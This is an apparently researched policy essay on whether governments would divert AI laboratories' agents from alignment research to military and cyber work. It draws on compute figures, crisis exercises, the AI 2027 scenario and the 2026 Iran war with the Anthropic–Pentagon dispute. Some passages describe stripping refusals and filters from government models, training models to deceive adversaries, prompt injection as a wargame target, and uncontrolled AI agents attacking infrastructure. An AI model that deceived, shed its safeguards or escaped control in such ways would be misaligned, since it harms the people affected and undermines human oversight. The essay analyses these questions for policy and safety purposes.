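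Few of these chips are idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses most of its compute for research and internal use, and that the company says customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply. Anthropic could move chips to military agents quickly, but only by stopping or slowing something else.

### Permission

A model that can break into a network will often refuse to do so because its developer has added safeguards, some of which take longer to remove than others. Filters are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and a developer can turn them off for one customer by changing a setting. Access limits are decisions about who gets an account. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so removing them takes further training, though the developer may be able to supply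 a research model instead.

A laboratory may have a less restricted version ready before any crisis. AISI ran its December test with the Astra models' cyber safeguards off, so versions that would carry out a simulated attack already existed. Developers also make models specifically for governments, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced in June 2025 for American national security agencies. The company said these models refuse less when working with classified information and better understand intelligence and defense documents. A government version can still refuse some requests, and the company can forbid certain uses by contract. CNAS traces a related dispute, the early-2026 confrontation between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, partly to different views on how to deal with unreliable or misaligned models.

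After its refusals are removed, a model still has to be taught when to comply. According to the think tank's paper, developers have mostly tried to make models helpful, honest and harmless. National security work can require a model to withhold information from someone without clearance, deceive an adversary or assist in the use of force. The model would have to do these things only for authorized people in authorized circumstances. Teaching that distinction takes much longer than switching off a filter, and training a model for harmful tasks can affect its behavior on other tasks. A government in a hurry might skip the training and rely on human supervisors to catch mistakes.

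So a willing laboratory could give permission within days, at least for models it had already prepared. Premise 2 concerns whether a laboratory would be willing, or whether a government could force it.

### Access

Getting access to classified information and networks is usually the slowest part of the change. The United States classifies secret information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and keeps much of it on networks separate from the public internet. People need a clearance at the right level, which can take months to get, and a work-related reason to see the particular information. A computer system needs official authorization before it can operate on one of these networks. To run Claude there, someone has to copy its weights onto approved chips in a secure facility, and cleared staff have to install and maintain it.

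Agents moved to a classified network would lose most of their working environment. Anthropic's internal agents rely on the company's code, tools and screening software. A government that wanted to run thousands of agents on such a network would have to install the screening software there or build a replacement. Without screening software, officials would have to trust the agents more or run fewer of them.

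Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of its most important defense needs. They blamed mostly a lack of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. They thought China was well ahead because it had already integrated its AI companies with its armed forces. They also called for new investment in national laboratories like their own, so they have an interest in describing a large gap. Still, the United States did run short of classified computing during the 2026 Iran war.

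Organizations also restrict what AI systems can see and do. According to CNAS, systems for intelligence analysis see only some of the data, and systems that help plan operations can't execute decisions. Cyber systems run in closed test environments under human oversight. These limits reduce the damage a faulty model can do but make models less useful, and the pressure to relax them grows as models improve. In a crisis, officials could lift these limits much faster than they could build a secure data center.

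Some missions can start without secret information. Agents running on a laboratory's own chips can search commercial and open-source software for flaws, and a government could use the findings to repair its own systems or to attack someone else's. Agents can also work on the mathematics of encryption or summarize foreign newspapers. Choosing a target, comparing the newspapers with intercepted messages and carrying out an attack would usually require classified access.

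### How much work the agents could do

Anthropic's 30,000 agents make it possible to put a rough ceiling on the labor that a single laboratory could transfer. Suppose all of them ran day and night for a week:

30,000 agents × 168 hours = 5,040,000 agent-hours

5,040,000 agent-hours / 40 = 126,000 forty-hour weeks

The second line assumes that an agent-hour is worth an hour of human work. The US Cyber Mission Force, which carries out the military's cyber operations, was planned to have about 6,200 people in 133 teams before the Pentagon decided to add more. On these assumptions, the agents would do about 20 times as much work in a week as a force of that size.

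The true figure is lower. The 30,000 agents may not all run through nights and weekends. Agents spend some of their hours waiting for programs to finish or pursuing ideas that fail, and copies of the same model may all get stuck at the same point. On some tasks, however, an agent can do more in an hour than a person because it reads and writes code much faster, though that advantage shrinks when the next step depends on human approval or a reply from a distant computer.

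The need for supervision would reduce the total further. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's filing. If all of them, including lawyers and salespeople, spent forty hours a week overseeing agents, each would oversee about 24 agent-hours per hour worked. OpenAI's agents already need human help with many of their longer tasks. An unfamiliar military problem would probably require more help, from people with security clearances.

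Even so, the agents' total output would be small only if an agent-hour were worth a very small fraction of a human hour. If 20 agent-hours equaled one hour of useful human work, the 30,000 agents would still supply about as many hours as the Cyber Mission Force. But they would supply only technical work. Members of the force also decide which operations are worth the risk, obtain legal authority for them and answer for the results, and a government could not hand those duties to a laboratory's agents.

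### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 holds best for cyber work outside classified networks. The agents have most of the skills and the chips are suitable, so a willing laboratory could probably have thousands of agents finding and fixing software flaws within days. Agents could probably start on some of the mathematics of code-breaking just as quickly, though nobody can say whether they would find anything. For attacks on a foreign military, the models might be ready well before the secure computers and cleared staff. Intelligence agencies face the same delay, and it is also hard for them to know whether an agent's analysis is any good. Agents could begin calculations for weapons design almost at once, but few crises would last long enough to produce a new weapon.

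A government can shorten these delays by preparing. If it has already installed a model on its classified networks, cleared the staff and signed the contracts, only the last few steps remain when a crisis begins. If it hasn't, alignment research could lose compute before the military gains anything from it, because a laboratory might stop experiments and set chips aside for the government while officials are still arranging how to use them.

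## What governments would ask for, according to scenarios and crisis exercises

Laboratories may be able to supply thousands of agents within days, but the diversion argument also depends on premise 2, that a government would want the agents and could get them. No great-power crisis has tested this premise since laboratories began running agents in large numbers, so much of the evidence comes from strategists' arguments, a detailed scenario, and exercises in which officials and analysts acted out an imaginary crisis.

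### The case for mobilizing

The most dramatic reason to mobilize research agents is that they might decide a war. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the policy research organization RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans in the field. He warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can match humans at any intellectual task, might suddenly provide a "wonder weapon", a capability that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was a system so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's defenses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike". In nuclear strategy, a splendid first strike destroys an enemy's weapons before they can be fired.

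To prepare such a strike, agents would search thousands of programs for unknown flaws, write code to exploit them, and keep that code in reserve. The attacker would then exploit many of the flaws at once, perhaps to attack radar, communications and fuel supplies, before the defender could fix more than a few.

A government with no plan to strike first would still have a reason to ask for the laboratories' best models, because they can find flaws in its own systems as well as an enemy's. If an enemy's agents can find a flaw within days, the defender has to find and fix it sooner, and a weaker model will miss flaws that a stronger one catches. The Los Alamos paper by Generous and colleagues suggests reasons outside cyber operations. An enemy that found a faster way to factor large numbers could read much encrypted traffic, and one that became much better at detecting undersea vehicles could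 threaten the submarines that some countries rely on to deter a nuclear attack.

Even someone who cared only about alignment research could accept an argument for mobilizing. A country that loses a war may lose its data centers and power supply, or the freedom to decide how its laboratories develop AI. Diverting some AI agents from alignment research would then be justified if it allowed that research to continue at all.

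A simple calculation shows when that is true. Let p be the chance of defeat without mobilization, q the chance with it, and d the share of the alignment window's research that diversion costs. If defeat would end all the research, mobilization increases the expected amount of research when

(1 − d)(1 − q) > 1 − p

In the earlier example, diverting half the agents for six months takes away an eighth of the research that could be done in a two-year window. If the chance of defeat is 20 percent without mobilization, mobilizing preserves more research on average only if it cuts that chance to less than about 8.6 percent. In an eight-month window, the same diversion takes away three eighths of the research. Even certain victory would then leave only 62.5 percent of it, compared with an expected 80 percent without mobilization. These probabilities are invented, and a government would have better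 reasons than alignment research to avoid defeat. But the example suggests that "we must win to keep doing safety work" is a much better argument if the window is long.

The argument also assumes that defeat would end the research. A country could lose a confrontation over Taiwan without losing its laboratories, and the winner might also do alignment research. According to a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is dedicated to building "safe and controllable" AGI. That is a stated aim, and it is weak evidence of what the institute would do during a war.

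Some writers reject the idea of a wonder weapon. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls it "both dangerous and misguided" and traces it to the Manhattan Project. According to the article, AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, and its mere existence would not win a war. Cyberattacks partly support this objection, because a defender who notices an attack can often fix the flaw it used, so an advantage based on secret flaws may not last long. A first strike would also have to disable the enemy's nuclear forces, or the enemy could use them to retaliate.

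Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different response to the same danger. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to advanced AI. Their strategy would still need agents for defensive work. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall separates the race with China for economic and military supremacy from the race to build superintelligence, which he describes as a contest between humanity and its own creations. He thinks the United States must win the first without causing a disaster in the second.

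I find the defensive case the most persuasive, since it doesn't depend on a decisive first strike.

An enemy with good agents of its own is enough reason for a government to divert research agents to military and cyber work. But a government may act on a belief in wonder weapons even if the belief is wrong, and it might then want something other than military work from the laboratories.

### A scenario in which the government wants faster AI research

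*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, as AI takes over AI research. It works out, step by step, how a government's requests might grow, but it is not evidence that a government would behave this way. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as their best guess, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and warn that it becomes much less certain after 2026.

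In late 2026 the Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though procurement rules slow the work. In February 2027 the company shows officials a new model, Agent-2. They are most interested in its hacking, because it is only slightly worse than the best humans and thousands of copies can run at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, but advisers talk the president out of it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the defense contract.

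China then steals Agent-2. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. By May, the defense contract requires security clearances for everyone working on the company's models. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who officials fear might become whistleblowers. By then, agents do so much of the work that losing these people barely slows the company.

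In August the White House draws up a plan to take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. It would do this under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry. The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, compared with DeepCent's 10 percent. The government holds the plan in reserve in case the American lead comes under threat.

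Before the story splits into two endings, the government wants OpenBrain's AI research to go faster because it sees a more capable model as the decisive weapon, and it never orders the company to take its agents off that research. A real government that thought the same way might press the laboratory to move agents from alignment to capability research. Alignment research could then lose agents even if none of them did military work, and the firms that lost their data centers would also lose any alignment research they had been running there.

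The dismissals would do a different kind of harm, because alignment research still needs people as well as agents. A laboratory that fired the people who knew what to ask could keep every agent assigned to alignment and still use the agents poorly. The clearance rule makes the dismissals fairly believable, since a government would need a reason to keep safety researchers on a classified project but could remove them by not clearing them.

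### What players asked for

RAND has studied American reactions to AI crises in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen players usually act as the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security. They hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options drafted by their staffs, and agree on advice for the president. They then hear a second briefing in which the situation has changed, usually for the worse. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

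Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a race between great powers. Predd, Chessen and Smith ran it six times (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, 2025). In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

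Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and saw opportunities to give laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would add to the laboratories' resources without taking away any of their agents. Players who worried most about falling behind China favored speeding up American progress or countering China's. Those who put more weight on AI safety were willing to give up some American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Belief in a first-mover advantage made players more aggressive. Predd and colleagues note that aggressive responses would require officials to bypass the government's usual procedures.

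Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times from spring 2025, starts with a cyberattack that disrupts vehicles, drones, water and power across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computer systems.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both at once, so some players wanted a faster way to analyze AI systems and trace attacks. Many noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and some suggested partnerships with laboratories. In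 all four runs, at least some players also wanted a plan for rapidly developing and deploying AI for cyberdefense. This is the clearest demand for the laboratories' help in any of the exercises, and it is the kind of military work that research agents can start soonest.

Two other requests could affect alignment research in opposite ways. Players thought the government should isolate data centers that might be compromised, whoever had launched the attack. If those data centers ran a laboratory's experiments, alignment research could stop even if the military got no agents. But players also wanted to understand a rogue AI's goals and how to communicate with it. Alignment researchers know more about those questions than most people in government, so a rogue AI crisis might bring money and attention to part of their work.

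The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, ran an exercise closer to an ordinary military crisis. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) describes a game on July 21, 2026, in which members of two House committees played the American side. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The game was set in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks American troops would need.

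Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, including logistics software and prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material an AI system reads). A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. It then added attacks on logistics software and the IT firms that connect shippers with their customers. In the last move, it attacked the data and permissions of AI systems that schedule and route cargo, which the Americans had left undefended.

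The scoring rule helps explain why a defender might want so many agents. Suppose the attacker has six tokens and can put them all on one target. A defender who does not know which target the attacker will choose needs at least four tokens on each of the ten, or 40 in all, to be sure of losing none. Real defense can take fewer resources, because fixing one widely used program may protect several ports at once. Still, defenders could use a great deal of automated labor, because they have to search everywhere for flaws when an attacker may need only one.

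In CSIS's account, RAND's summary of Two Moonshots, and RAND's report on Robot Insurgency, no player moved a laboratory's research compute to military work or protected compute for alignment research. The Robot Insurgency report lists seven capabilities and five plans that players wanted, and neither list includes alignment research or the allocation of research compute. The omission is a little surprising, since RAND built that scenario around losing control of AI.

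### What such exercises can show

Exercises are good for finding questions that officials have not prepared for, but much worse for predicting what a government will do, because the designers decide which choices come up. The members of Congress in Red Kraken could defend ports, railways or software, but could not buy 10,000 agents from a laboratory and decide which research to interrupt. Players in RAND's exercises could propose their own measures, but they had only two hours and no compute budget to divide. No one reassigned research compute or protected alignment research, but given these limits, that is weak evidence that a real government wouldn't. The lack of protection for alignment research does suggest that the subject may not occur to officials who are worrying about water and power.

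Players in crisis exercises tend to ask for whatever the scenario makes urgent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about AI-designed viruses, in which 119 participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. If a real crisis began with cyberattacks, officials would probably ask for cyberdefense first. The exercises provide less evidence about how many agents officials would want, how long they would keep them, or whether they would accept a slower model to avoid disrupting the laboratory's research.

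The players are also an imperfect sample of the people who would decide in a real crisis. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places across Robot Insurgency's four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The designers changed the scenario slightly between runs, so the runs are not exact repetitions of one experiment.

Published reports cover only a small part of this work. Those on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total, whereas RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says the center has run hundreds of simulations. Girven, writing about the series, said a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, would follow. Most published exercises concern American decisions, but *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in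 Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

A better test of premise 2 would give players a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, already divided among customers, capability research and alignment research. The military would request some of the chips, and the players would have to decide whose work to stop. Running the game with both short and long crises would show whether players returned the chips afterward. The exercises so far support the claim that officials would want AI for defense, but don't show whether officials would take it from research.

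### Contracts, pressure and priority orders

A government could get AI agents' labor in three ways. It could sign a contract, as American agencies did with universities and firms in the 1940s, and pay a laboratory to run agents on military problems. It could threaten a reluctant company with the loss of government business or other restrictions. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made this possibility less theoretical. Or it could issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make companies fill defense orders before those of other customers. The company would still have to find the chips, and could take them from customers, model training or alignment research. These methods overlap, since a company that expects an order has reason to sign a contract while it can still negotiate the terms.

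A priority order applies more clearly to a product that a laboratory already sells than to one it would have to make specially. Access to a released model is an existing product, but a research model or a version trained to carry out attacks may not be, and a company could challenge an order for either. The plan in *AI 2027* to give rivals' data centers to OpenBrain would require a much broader reading of the law. Congress must periodically renew many of the act's powers, so what a president could order would depend on the law in force at the time.

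The best-known use of the Defense Production Act on AI companies was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers report on their most powerful models. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* calls this an unprecedented use of the act to regulate the commercial AI market. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order showed that a president was willing to apply the act to AI companies, but a demand for information is much easier to meet than a demand for thousands of agents.

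Forecasters expect cooperation more than compulsion. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. The average estimate was 34 percent, divided as follows:

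| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

Nationalization and legal compulsion together account for 7 of the 34 percentage points. The participants thought a government would prefer less coercive methods, partly because these would let it draw on more private talent. If a government did lead such a project, they gave a 46 percent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it, which implies about a 16 percent chance overall.

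The 34 percent forecast answers a different question from premise 2. It covered only cases in which the government decided when to start and stop the model's training and also acquired the resulting model. Hiring 10,000 existing agents for six months would not qualify, though it would be much easier to arrange. The question also did not specify a crisis. In a crisis, officials would be more willing to compel a company and would have less time to negotiate. The participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and few changed their minds after discussion. The workshop is more useful as a guide to how a government would proceed. It would probably try a contract first and might never need an order.

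### China's power over its laboratories

China has broader legal powers to obtain civilian resources. Its National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition them after it declares a mobilization, and its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work. Lin (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, argues that the line between commercial and military data in China often means less in practice than the law suggests. Logistics records, consumer locations and cloud computing data can become militarily useful once the state combines them with its own intelligence. Lin's argument is about data, but a government that treats commercial data as a source of state power would probably see commercial AI agents in much the same way.

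Even so, the Chinese military often contracts for technology in peacetime, perhaps because a willing supplier does better work than a coerced one. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines its published requests for AI systems, which are surprisingly open about sensitive capabilities. They include tools for finding American ships and submarines, countering satellites, and creating and detecting deepfakes. The requests don't show how the military would behave in a war, when the state could keep its contracts and also issue compulsory orders.

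China also has national AI programs that it could redirect without first taking over a private company. SCSP counted at least two that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and noted in January 2025 that the United States had no explicitly named program of its own. *AI 2027* describes a much larger step, in which China's leading researchers merge into one group around DeepCent and share their chips. The merger takes about a year in the scenario, which is too long to complete during a short crisis.

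The Chinese government might find it easier than the American government to order a laboratory to change tasks, but that authority would not give it more chips. According to the Lawfare article, export controls leave the United States with a clear advantage in compute, although China has ways around them. If Chinese laboratories have less compute to spare, each military agent would displace more of their other work, and China might lose a larger share of its alignment research than the United States would.

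## What the United States did with commercial AI models in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the air campaign that followed, Operation Epic Fury, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with the help of commercial language models. The war shows how a government obtained commercial AI for a real war, and what happened when one supplier objected to the terms. It can't show what Washington would demand in a confrontation with China, because it was a regional war and Iran was not racing American laboratories to build advanced AI.

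### How language models reached Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon program that used AI to spot possible targets in drone video. Google, its main industrial partner, withdrew a year later after thousands of employees protested, and the data analytics company Palantir took over. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the program became the Maven Smart System, which combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web and turns it into targeting recommendations. Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the military.

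The Pentagon had already done the slow work of getting Anthropic's Claude authorized and installed before the first strikes of the war. The government and military had used the company's tools since 2024, according to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to put models on classified networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. Some of this work came through Palantir, whose customers used Claude to find patterns in large volumes of classified data, as Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*.

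Analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone footage. The data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets and write one-page reports for superiors, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting. Maven can also search libraries of intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). The Pentagon would not give specific examples from Iran. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference. Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026) quotes him describing the steps after a target is detected as little more than a series of mouse clicks.

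AI mainly sped up targeting. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. The official total averages about 340 targets a day over the whole campaign.

Speed did not fix bad information. On the first day of the war, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Critics linked the strike to AI-assisted targeting, but nobody has shown publicly that a language model chose the school or could have caught the mistake. Stanley said a human always analyzes the situation before a decision. But a person reviewing hundreds of targets a day has less time for each one, and an old record can look current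 in a one-page summary.

It is unclear how much each company's model contributed. In March, CBS News reported that Claude was the only large AI system that had operated on the Defense Department's classified systems. The Decoder reports that Stanley told a federal court in June that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, was one of four models supporting operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, including the strikes on Iran. The government claims that Grok helped American forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*. But the sentence from Stanley's declaration quoted in On Line Opinion's *Grok AI and the new era of AI-enabled warfare* credits "MSS frontier workflows", meaning Maven's use of advanced models in general. The declaration was also meant to protect xAI's data center from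 a lawsuit, so the government had a reason to emphasize Grok.

### The shortage of classified computing

Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026). Peak daily use of its language models rose 4,425 percent during the war and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Classified use of the platform rose 89 percent from one month to the next, and unclassified use rose 38 percent. A peak exaggerates the lasting change, but token use grew so much more than the number of users that much of the growth probably came from giving the models longer documents and longer tasks.

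According to a column carried by Devdiscourse, Stanley said demand used up the available classified computing capacity almost immediately. Breaking Defense reported milder remarks from him at a conference in May, where he described an "insatiable appetite" for AI and a dramatic increase in the compute it required, and said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?" In September, Mazol still called compute one of the department's biggest challenges. The shortage looks real, but its size is unknown because neither official said how many chips the department had or how much work it had to delay.

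A rough calculation suggests that the Pentagon was short of approved chips in secure buildings, and that the war needed few chips by a laboratory's standards:

20,000,000,000 tokens / 86,400 seconds ≈ 231,000 tokens per second

231,000 / 100 tokens per second per chip ≈ 2,300 chips

The assumed 100 tokens per second is low for a modern data-center chip serving many users at once. Even at that rate, the 2,300 chips required are about 1 percent of the 220,000 Nvidia GPUs that Anthropic was to get at a single site. The Pentagon would have needed more chips, perhaps several times as many, to handle busy hours and networks that can't share spare capacity. That would still be a small part of one large laboratory's supply.

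The laboratories' own chips were of limited help because they were in commercial data centers, where Mazol explained that the department can't train a model on classified data. In a short crisis, this rule would protect alignment research somewhat, since a government can't move more secret work onto a laboratory's agents than its secure data centers can run. The rule wouldn't limit unclassified work, such as searching commercial software for flaws.

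### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon started before the war. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Talks broke down, and on February 27, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products off its systems within 180 days and barred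 contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the military's rules could not be "in the hands of one private company". A commander who relies on Claude has a practical reason to agree, because a refusal during an operation could get people killed. Michael also thought that, regardless of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often.

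In November Michael gave a broader reason. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. His complaint is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that only two restrictions remained, or with Claude's use in Maven, a battlefield management tool. He may have been describing the company's ordinary terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

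Anthropic refused because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it called the designation unlawful retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. According to the headline of Mathews's report (2026), *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products*, Palantir's chief executive denied that anyone meant to use AI products for domestic surveillance. Even if he was right about intentions, the Pentagon wanted terms that would have allowed any lawful use.

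The two restrictions did not keep Claude out of the war. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the targeting work did not necessarily violate the restrictions, because a human made the final decision.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under one of them, Section 3252. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Lin held that this did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the department had violated the First Amendment, acting from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic.

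On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov, the government version of the model, after deployment. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, which Anthropic had since fixed.

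If that interpretation stands, the Pentagon could exclude a supplier because its model is trained to refuse certain requests. Laboratories that want military contracts would then have a reason to remove such refusals from the versions they sell to the government.

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, and that Hegseth had not given it the required notice and chance to respond. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials supported the company, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek,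 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

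### Seven months to remove Claude

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude a day before the start of a war in which the Pentagon relied on it. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 Michael said about 90 percent had been moved, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago". On October 5, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than a month after his deadline, a department official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether.

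The BBC's sources contradict Michael about Maven. They said that the department was still using Claude for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran as late as the week before October 5, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Many of these sources were anonymous, and Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition. Both accounts could be partly true if Michael meant the main Maven workflows and the sources meant smaller tools built around them. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown, said the delay showed that such models are not "plug and play".

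Copying Claude onto a chip takes little time, but its users build up prompts, software connections and habits that fit that model, and a replacement has to work with all of them. A laboratory that lends agents to the military during a crisis might therefore find it hard to take them back afterward, because officials would have arranged their work around the agents.

The department never had to force Anthropic to give way, because other suppliers were willing. It signed contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, on terms that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Michael said some Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

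Refusing hurt Anthropic mainly through lost business, which the company puts at billions of dollars. It still raised $81.3 billion in its November stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. An excluded laboratory also keeps its chips and research agents. Such pressure may frighten other laboratories into cooperating, but it is a poor way to obtain the agents of one that refuses. A government that badly needed those agents would have to offer better terms or use a stronger power, such as a priority order.

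### What a later crisis would inherit

Before the war, the Pentagon had started giving commercial AI to most of its workforce. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a single portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The dispute ended plans to add Claude, but the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for sensitive but unclassified data on the portal. Stanley wants to extend the portal to higher classification levels.

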